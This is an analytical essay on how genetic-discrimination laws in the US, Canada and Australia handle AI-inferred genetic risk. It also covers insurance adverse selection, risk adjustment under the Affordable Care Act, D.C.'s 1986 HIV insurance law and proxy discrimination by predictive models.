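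| Definition | Gene test result | Family history | AI guess from purchases | Age estimate from DNA marks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GINA | Protected | Protected | Not protected | Doubtful |
| Canada | Protected | Not protected | Not protected | Probably protected |
| Australia | Protected | Not protected | Not protected | Probably protected if meant to predict disease |
| California | Protected | Not protected | Not protected | Doubtful |
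| Illinois from 2027 | Protected | Protected | Not protected | Probably protected as a biomarker |

All five laws protect the test result but not the AI's estimate. The answers in the last column are predictions, since no court seems to have ruled on these estimates under any of the five.

GINA defines a genetic test as an analysis of DNA, RNA, chromosomes, proteins or metabolites (small molecules the body's chemistry produces) that "detects genotypes, mutations, or chromosomal changes". A methylation test analyzes DNA, but the marks it measures are not mutations. GINA separately protects information about illness in a person's family. That protection might cover an AI system's inference from online obituaries that the woman's mother had died of breast cancer, but not an inference from a pattern in her own shopping.

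Under Canada's act, a test counts as genetic if it examines a person's chromosomes, DNA or RNA with an aim such as predicting disease. Rud and Uberoi think the courts would probably include methylation tests, though the wording is not entirely clear. Newer age estimates that measure proteins would fall outside the act, so an insurer barred from using methylation estimates could switch to those for the same purpose.

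California excludes family history questions and routine blood tests, unless someone runs the test to obtain genetic information. Earlier in 2026 the bill also dealt with biomarker results, but the final text does not mention them. Illinois has moved the other way. The Alzheimer's Impact Movement's *Illinois Passes Privacy Protection for Alzheimer's* explains that blood tests can now detect amyloid and tau, proteins associated with Alzheimer's. Detecting them previously took a brain scan or a lumbar puncture. Because these blood tests do not examine genes, a law limited to genetic tests could miss them.

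### What the Australian definition leaves out

Australia's act protects information about genetic testing, including whether someone has had a test, plans one or has been advised to have one. It does not protect information about a disease that a doctor has diagnosed. The Treasury's statement gives the example of Huntington's disease, a name used for both the inherited variant and the illness. A test that finds the variant years before any symptoms is protected, but a later diagnosis based on symptoms is not.

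The Treasury reasoned that information about a person's predisposition falls within the definition because it "can generally only be identified through genetic testing". AI inference weakens that assumption. A model that estimates the chance of a BRCA1 variant from purchases, searches and a family tree does no genetic testing, so its output is not information about a genetic test. The estimate would be much less reliable than a laboratory result, but it may still be worth acting on, as the insurer's predictions were at 14% precision.

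The 2025 draft did cover some inferences. Its definition of genetic testing included analyzing biomarkers, or proteins and other products of a person's genes, to infer a genetic variant or predict disease. Using an AI model to guess a variant from blood results would have counted as a genetic test. The life insurers' council asked the government to delete the passage, arguing that it would cover ordinary tests for cholesterol, blood sugar and iron. In June 2026, after the act had passed, the council was still asking for a narrower definition, which suggests that the passage survived in some form. Even if it did, it would not cover inferences from data such as shopping history, which is not a product of a person's genes.

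Before the bill passed, the Australian Human Rights Commission warned of a related gap in its *Comments* (2025). Insurers could sidestep the ban by inferring a test result from someone's medical care, so the commission asked for the definition to include inferred genetic information. A healthy 30-year-old who has a breast scan every year, for example, has probably learned something from a genetic test. The commission's wording would have covered conclusions drawn from screening, medication, clinical trials or "any other indirect method". Tiller made a similar proposal, and another submission asked for a ban on risk scores and other proxies substantially informed by genetic data.

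The Senate committee recommended passing the bill unchanged. It was not convinced that the amendments were necessary, and noted that the Treasurer can change the definition by regulation and that the government must review the ban after five years. The Treasurer's power is an advantage because a government could use it to add inferred information to the definition without a new act. The draft regulations of June 2026 did not do so. They listed 14 predispositions, including BRCA1 and Lynch syndrome (an inherited risk of bowel and other cancers), but protected only information relating to tests for them.

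Australian disability law covers future and imputed disabilities, but it exempts insurers whose decisions are reasonable in light of data or other relevant information. The 2026 act removes that exemption only for protected genetic information. An insurer that refused someone because of an AI guess could therefore defend the decision by citing the accuracy of the model's past guesses, and a more accurate model would strengthen that defense.

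Whether the omission is a mistake depends on what the ban is for. The Treasury's stated aim is to encourage people to take genetic tests. Leaving out guesses based on shopping does little to undermine that aim, since an insurer can make them whether or not the person has had a test. Leaving out inferences from medical care does undermine it, because a woman who expects insurers to notice her yearly scans has a reason to avoid the scans, or the test that would lead to them. If the aim is to stop insurers from charging people more because of their genes, both omissions matter.

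A drafter who wants that broader protection could define the protected trait as any belief that a person has a genetic predisposition, however the company arrived at it and whether or not it is true. The insurers' objection to the 2025 draft shows the drawback. Most measurements of the body reflect genes to some extent, so a broad definition could interfere with questions about cholesterol that insurers have always asked. The rule would also miss a company that trained a model to predict deaths directly without forming any belief about genes, which is a problem of proxy discrimination.

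### Regulating the decision instead of the trait

Maryland has banned food retailers from using personal data to set prices, The Straits Times reported. The ban doesn't depend on a defined trait, so it applies whether a shop infers that a customer is pregnant, diabetic or in a hurry, and whether or not the inference is right. It is meant to cover information such as an AI guess from purchases, which all five genetic laws miss.

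A case is also easier to prove under a rule like Maryland's. A pregnant shopper or an investigator would need to show that the store used personal data to set her price, whereas under a trait-based ban she would have to show that the store charged her more because of her pregnancy. Testers could look for signs of this by sending shoppers with different profiles to buy the same item at the same time. If the prices differed, the store would have to explain why, and there are fairly few innocent explanations.

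Such a rule also forbids harmless and even welcome uses of data. Strictly applied, it could stop a shop from offering a discount to a customer it had inferred to be poor. It covers only one kind of decision in one industry, so the same shop could still use that inference to choose which job applicants to interview. Legislators can probably accept a blanket rule for grocery prices, because shops long charged everyone the same price. They could not tell an employer to ignore all personal data when hiring, and telling a life insurer to do so would end individual pricing.

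A rule about a decision therefore suits cases where nobody has a good reason to treat people differently. If some personal facts are relevant and others are off limits, the law has to name the forbidden ones, which brings back the problems of definition and proof.

### Fear of testing

Genetic laws are meant to reassure people as well as restrain companies, and there is considerable evidence that fear of insurers deters people from testing. *DNA Screen*, a Monash study that tested about 10,000 young Australian adults for inherited risks of cancer and heart disease, found a high-risk variant in roughly one in 50. When its researchers surveyed people who had signed up but not taken the test, more than half cited insurance, according to BioNews' *Australia's genetic discrimination ban* (2026). The Senate inquiry heard of an Australian study of families with bowel cancer in which more than twice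 as many participants declined testing once researchers explained the possible effect on their insurance.

The second finding is stronger because it concerns what people did, and it suggests that information about insurance can itself change the decision. Survey answers are less reliable, since people may give insurance as a respectable reason for a choice they made on other grounds. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1798 (Wilson)* (2026) quotes the ALS Association, a US patient group, as reporting that 28% of individuals in a randomized study declined genomic research for fear of insurance discrimination. This figure also needs care, because the effect is much smaller if 28% is a share of the people who declined instead of everyone invited.

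American evidence suggests that a ban may not remove the fear of genetic discrimination. Miller and Tucker (2018), in *Privacy Protection, Personalized Medicine, and Genetic Testing*, compared rates of genetic testing for cancer risk across US states with different privacy laws. They found no effect on testing from laws against genetic discrimination. Testing was more common where the law gave patients control over who else could receive their results, and less common where it required informed consent. Few people had such tests in the years they studied, so they could have missed a modest effect of the discrimination laws. They studied state laws, and a federal law might have reassured people more.

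One likely reason for the weak effect is that few people know about the laws. In a 2010 survey, fewer than 20% of adults knew of such laws, although more than 80% thought laws covering life insurance were important (Parkman et al., 2015, *Public Awareness of Genetic Nondiscrimination Laws in Four States*). People who know about GINA may still have good reason to worry, since it does not cover life insurance.

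### Complaints and cases

Few people have used GINA. Through most of the 2010s the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that handles job discrimination, received roughly 200 to 330 genetic charges a year, well under 1% of its total. This might mean that employers rarely discriminate on genetic grounds or that workers rarely find out, and the numbers alone don't show which. An insurance-industry opinion piece in Capitol Weekly, *Restricting underwriting could cost taxpayers billions*, relies on similarly ambiguous evidence when it reports no known complaints about California life insurers' use of genetic results.

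The best-known GINA case was about acquiring genetic information. A company that ran a grocery warehouse in Georgia wanted to find out who was leaving feces around the building, so it took cheek swabs from two workers and compared their DNA with DNA from the feces. Neither matched. The company argued that the comparison revealed nothing about the workers' health, but the judge held that GINA covered it. In 2015 a jury awarded the men $2.225 million, though a statutory cap on damages meant they could keep far less. The workers knew about the swabs, so they had no trouble proving their case.

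Federal enforcement has followed a similar pattern. The agency's first GINA lawsuit, which the fabric distributor Fabricut settled for $50,000 in 2013, involved a medical exam that included questions about family illnesses. In 2023 the retailer Dollar General paid $1 million to settle a similar claim. The success of these cases is little evidence of how GINA would perform against an AI inference, which, unlike a question on a medical form, leaves no witness or document unless the company keeps a log.

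Australia tried self-regulation first. From July 2019, life insurers in the Financial Services Council, an industry body, agreed not to ask for genetic test results on policies below certain limits, such as A$500,000 of death cover. They could still ask for results above those limits, and the industry wrote and oversaw its own rules. In June 2023, Monash researchers concluded that this moratorium was inadequate to prevent genetic discrimination. In a related survey, reported in InsuranceNewsNet's *Australians need more protection against genetic discrimination*, more than 90% of the health experts who responded wanted more government oversight.

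Monash researchers also pressed Parliament for a ban, so they were not neutral, but figures from an industry group are consistent with their findings. The Association of Superannuation Funds of Australia, which represents pension funds, cited 2021 research in which about 10% of people who disclosed a genetic test result were refused cover or offered worse terms. That figure has no comparison group, and some of those people might have received worse terms anyway because of their family history. The legislated ban is two months old, too recent for evidence of its effects.

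### Race and names on job applications

The longest test of a ban on use is the ban on racial discrimination in hiring, which has applied to American employers since 1965. Employers can often guess an applicant's race from the name on the application. AI may soon create the same situation for other traits, in which using the trait is banned but inferring it takes almost no effort.

For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications for entry-level jobs at 108 of the country's largest companies. They randomly gave each application a distinctively Black or distinctively white name, so that a difference in responses could be traced to the name. Employers were 2.1 percentage points less likely to contact applicants with Black names than applicants with white names.

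The experiment shows that discrimination persists more than half a century after the ban took effect. It can't show how much worse discrimination would be without the ban, since there was no comparable group of large American employers free to discriminate. A name is also an imperfect signal of race and may suggest social class, though that would not make the practice harmless.

The differences between companies are more informative. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The researchers identified 23 companies as discriminating and expected only about 5% of those identifications to be wrong. Many large employers showed little sign of using the inference, even though it was free. Companies with federal contracts, which at the time faced extra government scrutiny of their hiring, tended to discriminate less. This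 is consistent with the chance of being caught deterring discrimination, although contractors may differ from other companies in other ways.

Discrimination was also more common at less profitable companies. A firm that weighed gains against penalties would discriminate only when doing so was profitable, so this pattern suggests that habit or prejudice influenced hiring along with calculation. A larger fine may deter such an employer less than the payoff model predicts, and changes to how it hires may do more to reduce discrimination. The researchers found smaller racial gaps at companies that centralized their recruiting.

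An applicant who hears nothing back from an employer cannot tell whether her name was the reason, and finding the pattern of discrimination took over 750 applications per company on average. A ban that relies on individual complaints would miss most of this discrimination. A regulator that sent its own test applications could find the worst offenders without knowing how they made their decisions. But testers can vary a name on a form far more easily than a genetic risk that an insurer's model has inferred from years of someone's purchases.

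## Removing the gain in insurance

If a company gains nothing by acting on an inference, a regulator doesn't have to catch it doing so. Insurance is the natural place to try removing the gain, because the money an insurer saves by avoiding a costly customer can be estimated and paid to the insurer. In the earlier example, where 10,000 applicants each pay a pooled premium of $2,080, paying the insurer $7,920 for each carrier it covers would cancel its gain from refusing them.

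An $80 charge on each of the 9,900 customers who are not carriers would raise $792,000, exactly enough to fund 100 payments of $7,920. People have long disagreed about whether non-carriers should have to pay this charge.

### Each person's own risk, or everyone's

Insurers want information about risk partly to win low-risk customers from rivals with lower prices, and partly to protect themselves against applicants who know more about their own risk than the insurer does. *Personalized health predictions challenge existing insurance frameworks* describes the case that worries insurers most, in which an applicant knows her genetic status and the insurer doesn't.

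The industry's idea of a just price is actuarial fairness, which Frees and Huang (2021), in *The Discriminating (Pricing) Actuary*, define as each customer paying only for their own risk. Under the rival idea, solidarity, members of a pool share responsibility for losses, as when farmers agree to rebuild any member's burned barn. By the actuarial standard, the pooled premium overcharges 99 people by $80 each, but under solidarity it is worse to charge the hundredth person $8,000 more for a gene she did not choose.

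Insurers have often presented the first view as a fact about the world, but a person's "own risk" depends on what the insurer can measure. Bunker (2014), a history thesis, quotes a Transamerica executive who told actuaries in 1986 that risk was like gravity and "not something you debate". Before the classifier, $2,080 was the best estimate of every applicant's cost. Afterwards, the insurer could call $3,113 the fair price for each of the 575 flagged people, although 495 of them cost it only $2,000. A new model would change their fair price again.

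People tend to accept a rating factor more readily if customers control it, as with smoking, or if it causes the loss. Frees and Huang add that a factor is harder to defend if using it discourages something socially valuable, such as genetic research. Acceptance also depends on the type of insurance, since many countries treat health insurance as something everyone should have, while life insurance is more often an ordinary purchase. Politics matters too. Krippner (2024), in *Gendered Market Devices*, asks why US insurers could still openly price by gender long after the law had stopped employers, landlords and lenders from using it.

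### When customers know more than the insurer

The price of $2,080 assumes that carriers and non-carriers buy the same amount of cover. Suppose instead that a law forbids the insurer to use genetic information without compensating it for the loss, and that every carrier knows their status from a test and buys five times as much cover as a non-carrier. Carriers then account for a larger share of the cover than of the customers, so the break-even price of each $100,000 unit rises. The last row of the table assumes a trait that makes a claim almost certain.

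| Carriers among applicants | Chance that a carrier claims | Price if all buy one unit | Price if carriers buy five units | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 10% | $2,080 | $2,385 | 15% |
| 10% | 10% | $2,800 | $4,857 | 73% |
| 1% | almost 100% | $2,980 | $6,712 | 125% |

Pooling people who have a rare trait with everyone else costs little if the trait raises their risk only moderately. Pooling becomes expensive when many people can accurately predict their own risk, or when a few people know they are almost certain to make a claim.

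The table also leaves out how people respond to the price. At $4,857, a non-carrier pays more than twice the $2,000 that her own risk costs. If half of the non-carriers gave up their cover, the price would rise to $6,211 and drive out more of them. Economists call this a death spiral, and it can end with only carriers in the market, paying $10,000 each.

Adverse selection also makes cheating on a ban more profitable. If 1% of applicants are carriers and each buys five units at $2,385, the insurer loses about $38,000 on the average carrier. Refusing the 575 flagged applicants would then save it almost $2.9 million, instead of the $594,000 in the simple example. If inference costs $1 a person and the chance of being caught is 5%, the penalty needed to deter the insurer rises from $11.7 million to about $57 million. A ban that hides information from insurers but not from customers therefore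 needs heavier enforcement.

Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1976 that insurers can also separate customers without inferring anything about them. Suppose everyone holds a $100,000 policy at $2,080, and a rival offers $95,000 of cover for $1,940. A non-carrier would save $140 and give up cover worth about $100 to her, so she switches. A carrier would give up cover worth $500, so she stays. The original insurer is left with carriers and loses money. In Rothschild and Stiglitz's model, high-risk people end up with full cover at a high price, while low-risk people get a cheap policy that covers too little to attract high-risk people. If high-risk people are rare, there may be no stable outcome. A rule against inferring a trait wouldn't prevent this kind of separation, because customers sort themselves by choosing a policy.

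### Estimates for genetic bans

Most older actuarial studies concluded that genetic tests would cause little adverse selection. They looked mainly at mutations in single genes, or at predictions based on a handful of variants, which was what the technology could then detect. One exception, a 2016 study for the Canadian Institute of Actuaries, considered rare mutations behind six conditions and predicted high adverse selection if insurers could not see test results.

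The more worrying technology is the polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of a million or more genetic variants to estimate someone's risk of a common disease. Azevedo, Beauchamp and Karlsson Linnér (2024), in *Genetic prediction and adverse selection*, estimated what would happen if customers knew their scores and insurers could not use them. They used health and genetic records from the UK Biobank, a research database of about 500,000 people. They studied critical illness insurance, which pays a lump sum when a doctor diagnoses a listed disease. In their model, people buy a policy at 35 and keep it until 65.

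They summarized the result with an "implicit tax". This is how much more than a fair price for her own risk a person must pay if she shares a price with everyone whose risk is at least as high as hers. Their main figure is the lowest tax faced by anyone in the bottom 80% of risk. In the invented example, with everyone buying one unit, it is 4% when 1% of applicants are carriers and 41% when 10% are. Nathaniel Hendren had earlier found taxes of 7–35% in market segments that insurers served and 43–83% in segments they had abandoned.

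| Policy covers | Customers know ordinary risk factors only | They also know today's genetic score | They also know a likely future score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coronary artery disease | 6% | 18% | 65–134% |
| Breast cancer | 7% | 37% | 58–110% |
| Prostate cancer | 6% | 60% | 87–427% |
| Six diseases, men | 9% | 31% | 54–244% |
| Six diseases, women | 9% | 27% | 46–146% |

Today's scores would leave the policies for six diseases in the range where markets still work, but future scores would push them out of that range. In a separate model of the market for heart disease cover, the share of people who buy falls from 30% to 21.4% with today's scores and to zero with future ones.

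These numbers are based on the assumption that everyone has a score, understands it and acts on it. If only 10% of people had one, there would be little selection however accurate the scores became. At 50%, future scores would still threaten the single-disease policies. Nobody knows when the better scores will arrive. Azevedo and colleagues also had to limit the sample to people of European ancestry, for whom the scores work best. Their results fit with *A simulation study for multifactorial genetic disorders*, in which accuracy affected premiums most and the share of people who knew their score also had a large effect.

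There is some evidence that people act on what they know. Azevedo and colleagues cite a study in which carriers of the Huntington's variant were five times as likely to own long-term care insurance, which pays for nursing and similar help. Huntington's is devastating and nearly certain for carriers, so a person with a moderately raised risk of diabetes would probably respond less.

The mutations most people associate with genetic discrimination, such as those in the BRCA genes, are unlikely to cause much adverse selection because they are rare and insurers can often gauge the risk from medical records or family history. The second reason no longer holds if a law also hides family history from insurers. In the health insurance model in *Classification risk in health insurance* (Holzapfel, 2023), banning insurers from using information about behavior also worsened adverse selection on genetic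 differences.

AI inference could reduce adverse selection. Azevedo and colleagues note that it would be milder if insurers got better at predicting disease from non-genetic data, but they expect slow progress because medical risk scores have improved only modestly since 1998. Those scores use a few clinical measurements, not the purchases, searches and family trees that an AI agent can gather. An insurer that could estimate its customers' genetic risk from such data would face less adverse selection, but only because the ban no longer protected the people it was meant for.

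### HIV in the District of Columbia

Washington, D.C. tried a ban without compensation in 1986, a year after a blood test for HIV became available. John Ray, the council member behind the bill, thought insurers had panicked and were using a test whose accuracy nobody had properly established, according to a Harvard Kennedy School teaching case. His law took effect that August. The Los Angeles Times' *AIDS Pushed as National Political Issue* reported that it forbade insurers to deny cover to people who tested positive and, for five years, to charge them more, while researchers established the reliability of the tests and the size of the risk.

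Opponents tried to overturn the law in Congress, which can overrule the District. The Senate voted 53 to 41 to void it, but the House had already blocked a vote, and the law survived. The insurers' trade association also sued, but a federal court found the law constitutional in *Am. Council of Life Ins. v. District of Columbia*.

Many life insurers then stopped selling new individual policies in the District. Adverse selection explains much of this. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights' *Handicap Protection for AIDS Victims in Washington, D.C.* (1989) reported that the District's health commissioner told a forum in 1987 that 1 in 100 local military recruits aged 18 to 30 had tested positive. Recruits were not typical insurance customers, but the figure suggests that the trait was about as rare as the one in the first row of the adverse selection table. Its danger was closer to that of the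 trait in the last row. Institutional Investor's *Bungling the AIDS Crisis* (1987) reported that medical researchers increasingly believed virtually everyone who tested positive would develop AIDS, which was then always fatal. Insurers also could not raise the price of an individual life policy each year to recover their losses.

Leaving also cost insurers little because the District was a small market, and they may have wanted to discourage other legislatures from copying it. California already restricted the use of the HIV antibody test, but insurers there could use substitutes such as a count of T-cells, the immune cells that the virus destroys. Ray's broader bill aimed to ban insurers from using any kind of AIDS test.

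The council gave way in December 1988. The D.C. Council's *Prohibition of Discrimination in the Provision of Insurance Amendment Act of 1988* (1989) let insurers test applicants and apply their usual standards to anyone who tested positive. In return, insurers had to:

- use a test method that the health commissioner had certified, with a published estimate of false positives;
- obtain written consent and give applicants up to 14 days to decide;
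- keep the results confidential, with fines of $500 to $5,000 for each improper disclosure.

Applicants could appeal a positive result, and anyone injured by a violation could go straight to court. These rules reduced the harm from mistakes and leaks, but infected people lost their most important protection, access to insurance.

Meanwhile, some insurers across the country had been guessing who might be infected with HIV. They avoided insuring people in jobs they associated with gay men, such as hairdressers and florists. An official at Gay Men's Health Crisis, a support group in New York, described a memo telling agents who sold group policies to exclude any occupation that did not involve much physical exertion. The memo also ruled out restaurant workers, even though, as he pointed out, their work is physical. Bunker calls this collection of stereotypes the "AIDS profile", a term from the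 legal scholar Katy Chi-Wen Li.

Eden, Mount and Miike (1988), in *AIDS and Health Insurance*, surveyed health insurers for the US Congress. Of the 62 commercial companies whose answers they used, 13 said they considered sexual orientation, even though insurance regulators had advised against it. The true number may have been higher, since companies were admitting this to a congressional office. None of the 48 application forms that companies supplied asked about orientation. The researchers could not tell how insurers determined it, but most likely the insurers inferred it.

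Regulators responded by listing the proxies. In July 1987, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which drafts model rules for states, issued *Medical/Lifestyle Questions and Underwriting Guidelines*, a bulletin that barred insurers from using marital status, living arrangements, occupation, gender, medical history, choice of beneficiary or zip code to establish an applicant's sexual orientation. The bulletin still let insurers vary prices by area if claims data justified it, and it offered no statistical method for finding proxies missing from the list. The District's 1989 amendment also forbade insurers to use lifestyle, occupation or choice of beneficiary to decide whom to test, and the D.C. Code still bars them from using such factors to predict AIDS.

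A blood test let an uninfected gay florist disprove an insurer's guess that he was infected, but an infected one who took it was almost certain to be refused. Gay Men's Health Crisis accepted testing for life insurance in New York in exchange for a ban on testing for health insurance, where refusal could leave someone without medical care.

That compromise did not settle who would pay for the care. New York's life insurers backed a state pool for people no company would insure, but legislators rejected it because the first year would cost $80 million. The insurers had not offered to contribute beyond what they would pay as employers. The chairman of Lincoln National, a large insurer, told Institutional Investor that no single industry should bear the cost.

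### Three rules that work together

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 spreads the cost of care across everyone who buys health insurance, with public subsidies. Three of its rules remove insurers' gain from inferring that someone is ill.

Guaranteed issue requires insurers to accept every applicant, and community rating bars them from basing prices on an individual's health. Under the act, prices for individual policies can vary only with age, tobacco use, location and family size, and an older adult pays at most three times as much as a young one. The act is broader than the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act, which protects only people without symptoms, as *The law of genetic privacy* points out. An insurer that infers from a calendar that an applicant is pregnant cannot turn her away or charge her more.

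Each of these rules fails without the other. An insurer that must accept everyone but can set any price will quote a sick person a price she can't pay. An insurer that must charge everyone the same price will refuse the sick, as the survey by Eden and colleagues suggests. Many health maintenance organizations, which provide care through their own network of doctors, could only accept applicants at a common rate or turn them away. They refused 24% of individual applicants. Commercial insurers, which could also charge more or exclude an existing condition, refused 8%.

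Even together, the two rules can ruin a market if healthy people stay out of it. In the 1990s, Washington State required insurers to accept everyone but did not make healthy people buy insurance, and by 1999 insurers had stopped selling new individual policies in most of the state. To bring healthy people in, the Affordable Care Act relied on subsidies that make insurance worth buying for many of them and on a tax penalty for going without it, which Congress cut to zero from 2019.

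The third rule, risk adjustment, deals with insurers that would still like to avoid sick customers. It works in four steps:

1. Each insurer records its members' diagnoses, which it knows from their medical claims.
2. A federal formula turns each member's age, sex and diagnoses into a score that predicts their cost relative to the average.
3. The government compares each plan's average score with the average for its market in that state, after allowing for the price differences that the law permits.
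4. Plans with healthier members than average pay into a pool, and plans with sicker members receive money from it. The payments add up to zero.

This applies the $7,920 payment and the $80 charge on a larger scale. An insurer that attracts only non-carriers pays $80 for each of them, and that money goes to an insurer that covers the carriers.

The payments have to be accurate, because cheap inference makes small errors worth exploiting. Suppose the formula pays 20% too little, and the insurer receives $6,336 for each carrier and pays $64 for each non-carrier. The insurer would then gain $118,800 by getting rid of the 575 flagged applicants, which is 20% of the original $594,000. If inference costs $50 a person, or $500,000 in all, it would be profitable only if the formula missed more than 84% of the extra cost. At $1 a person, it would be profitable if the formula missed more than 1.7%.

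### Choosing customers through the benefits

An insurer that cannot refuse anyone can still make its plan unattractive to people it would rather not cover. In 2015, Douglas Jacobs and Benjamin Sommers looked for this practice in 48 plans sold on the new insurance marketplaces. In 12 of them, patients had to pay at least 30% of the price of every drug in a common class of HIV medicines. A person with HIV would have spent over $3,000 a year more in such a plan than in the others, even after allowing for its lower premium. Most people comparing plans would never notice these charges, but someone with HIV would check for them.

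Michael Geruso, Timothy Layton and Daniel Prinz (2019) tested whether this reflected a search for profit by comparing what different groups of patients cost with what the marketplace system paid insurers for them. Risk adjustment and a temporary scheme for very expensive patients had removed the incentive to avoid most groups, but insurers still predictably lost money on patients who needed certain classes of drugs. Marketplace plans covered those drugs less generously than employers' plans, which had no such incentive to discourage patients. This is strong evidence of selection, because marketplace plans restricted the drugs used by patients for whom payments were too low, rather than expensive drugs in general.

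The insurer only needs to know that people who take certain drugs cost more than the formula pays, not which applicants have HIV. Customers then sort themselves, much as Rothschild and Stiglitz described, so a rule that blocked inferences about individuals would not stop this. Regulators can limit it by checking the benefits, which are public. Federal officials said in 2022 that placing all the drugs for a condition in the most expensive tier was presumptively discriminatory. They had also begun using some prescriptions, including those for HIV drugs, in the payment formula in 2018.

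Improving the formula doesn't necessarily end the selection. Jason Brown and colleagues studied private plans in Medicare, the US program for older people, after the government began adjusting payments for diagnoses in 2004. Insurers did less to avoid people with conditions the formula covered, but they kept attracting people who were cheaper than their scores predicted. An insurer with a better model than the regulator's can look for such people. The regulator can improve its model too, so the insurer's advantage depends on the gap between the two models, not on the accuracy of either one.

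### The data that compensation needs

Risk adjustment protects people only if someone has an accurate record of their illnesses, which is what blocking tries to prevent. Insurers that receive money for each diagnosis have a reason to find as many as possible. Geruso and Layton estimated in 2020 that private Medicare plans gave their members risk scores 6–16% higher than the same people would have had in traditional Medicare. Some of the extra diagnoses were probably real conditions that other doctors had missed, and some were exaggerations that cost taxpayers money. Capable AI makes it cheaper to search medical notes for either kind.

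The system can limit who sees the records. For the marketplaces, insurers load their data onto servers they control, and the government's software calculates the scores there, so no agency has to hold a central file of named patients. The insurers still have the diagnoses, and an insurer that also sells life policies might want to use them in that business.

Compensation is harder to apply to genetic risk in life insurance. A health insurer's costs this year depend largely on illnesses that already appear in its claims, but a life insurance policy can last for decades, and a healthy BRCA carrier has no claims that reveal the risk. To pay $7,920 for each carrier, a fund would need a register of genetic results to identify them.

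The fund could instead reimburse insurers for part of each claim. If it reimbursed 80%, financed by an equal charge on each policy, the gain from refusing flagged applicants would fall by 80% to $118,800, and nobody would need to know who carried the variant. But an insurer that pays only a fifth of each claim has less reason to check whether claims are genuine. If the fund reimbursed everything, the insurer would in effect only sell policies for a public scheme.

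Limiting the amount of cover is a simpler safeguard. Azevedo and colleagues note that Britain, the Netherlands and Sweden generally bar insurers from using genetic results but make exceptions for large policies or particular disorders. Australia's former industry code had similar thresholds. If nobody in the example could buy more than one unit without disclosing a test, the price would stay at $2,080. This protects people who want ordinary cover and stops those who know they are ill from buying very large policies.

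### Insuring against bad news

The approaches so far share costs after some people have learned their risk. The economist Jack Hirshleifer showed in 1971 that information can do harm just by arriving too early. Suppose a perfect and public test sorts the 10,000 applicants before anyone has bought a policy. Carriers now pay $10,000 and non-carriers $2,000. Total claims are unchanged, so the test has created no wealth, but it has exposed each applicant to a 1% chance of an $8,000 bill that nobody can now insure against. If a test could show exactly who would claim, those people would have to pay $100,000 for a policy worth $100,000, and insurance would disappear.

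Hirshleifer's argument applies to information that people can't use for anything else. A BRCA result can save a life by prompting earlier scans or surgery, so stopping the test would be a poor remedy. Some economists have instead proposed selling insurance against the result. In the example, a policy that pays $8,000 to anyone who turns out to be a carrier costs 1% of that, or $80. Non-carriers pay the same $80 under pooling, but here everyone pays it willingly because nobody yet knows who will need the money. Insurers could then use every genetic result to charge each person for their own risk, and carriers could afford their premiums.

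Alexander Tabarrok proposed in 1994 that people should have to buy insurance against a bad result before taking a genetic test. Without this requirement, some people would test in secret and buy the insurance only if the result was bad. John Cochrane suggested a version for health insurance in 1995. When a customer's long-term health outlook worsened, her insurer would pay a lump sum into an account reserved for future premiums. She could then afford the higher premiums at any company, and insurers would have no reason to avoid her.

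Some people already do a simple version of this by buying an ordinary life policy with a fixed premium, which the insurer can't raise if they later get bad news. In *Genetic discrimination by Australian insurance companies*, a survey of consumers' experiences with insurers, many respondents had arranged some cover before their genetic test, as Australian counselors commonly advise. Very few obtained life insurance at standard rates after a bad result. Buying early works for people who have money to spare and are old enough to buy a policy, but it doesn't help someone who needs more cover later, after having children.

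These proposals depend on people being able to buy insurance before anyone knows their risk. A woman whose mother carries a BRCA variant has a 50% chance of having inherited it, so a fair policy against the result costs her $4,000 in the example instead of $80. If the seller can estimate her chances from public family trees and her own purchases, the price will reflect much of her risk before she takes any test. Such inferences therefore shorten the time in which people can insure against being reclassified. The most reliable way to preserve that opportunity is to cover everyone from birth, which in practice means a compulsory public scheme.

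## Testing for discrimination through proxies

A life insurer can obey every genetic law and still charge people more for their genes. This can happen when it trains a model to predict deaths from thousands of ordinary facts about its customers, without asking about their DNA. If some of those facts improve the predictions only because they correlate with a harmful gene variant, carriers pay more, much as they would if the insurer had tested them.

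In *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, the law professors Prince and Schwarcz (2020) define proxy discrimination as the use of a neutral-looking factor whose usefulness comes at least partly from its link to a protected trait. In the classic case, which was deliberate, banks and insurers that could no longer openly refuse Black customers refused to serve mostly Black neighborhoods instead. A model can produce the same result when nobody intends it.

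### How a model replaces a forbidden trait

Prince and Schwarcz imagine a life insurer that, based on its model, charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans to have better access to genetic testing for BRCA variants. Members are more likely to have these variants in the family, so membership predicts claims. The insurer may not know that its model uses group membership, or why membership predicts claims.

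One can test whether membership is a proxy by adding each applicant's genetic risk to the model. Membership would probably then stop predicting claims, which would mean that it had been standing in for genetic risk. The same practice also harms Black applicants more than others, but Prince and Schwarcz think it would probably not be proxy discrimination by race, because membership would predict claims just as well in a model that included everyone's race. The harm to Black applicants is a disparate impact, meaning that a neutral rule hurts a protected group more than others without sufficient justification. Proxy discrimination always produces a disparate impact, but many disparate impacts have other causes.

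Their main claim is that a predictive model will rely on proxies whenever the law bars it from using a trait that carries information no permitted data capture more directly. A BRCA variant is such a trait because it causes disease. Other traits help prediction only because they stand in for something a model can measure directly, as when employers use race to guess whether someone has a criminal record. The argument is therefore strongest for genes, illness and pregnancy, and weaker for traits that employers use as crude stereotypes.

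A model can still discriminate through proxies after the obvious ones are removed. The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act covers family history and visits to genetic counselors as well as test results. A model that can't use those might use membership in the Facebook group, and a model that can't use that might combine location, browsing and shopping data. Each substitute may be a little less accurate than the last, but it is also harder for a regulator to recognize.

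Prince and Schwarcz argue from how such models work and do not measure the effect in a real model. How much a proxy matters depends on how closely it correlates with the trait.

### The arithmetic of a proxy

Suppose half of an insurer's customers have a protected trait. A neutral factor, perhaps owning a certain type of car, applies to 80% of customers with the trait and 20% of the rest. A customer's expected cost is 100, plus 50 if they have the trait and 10 if the factor applies to them.

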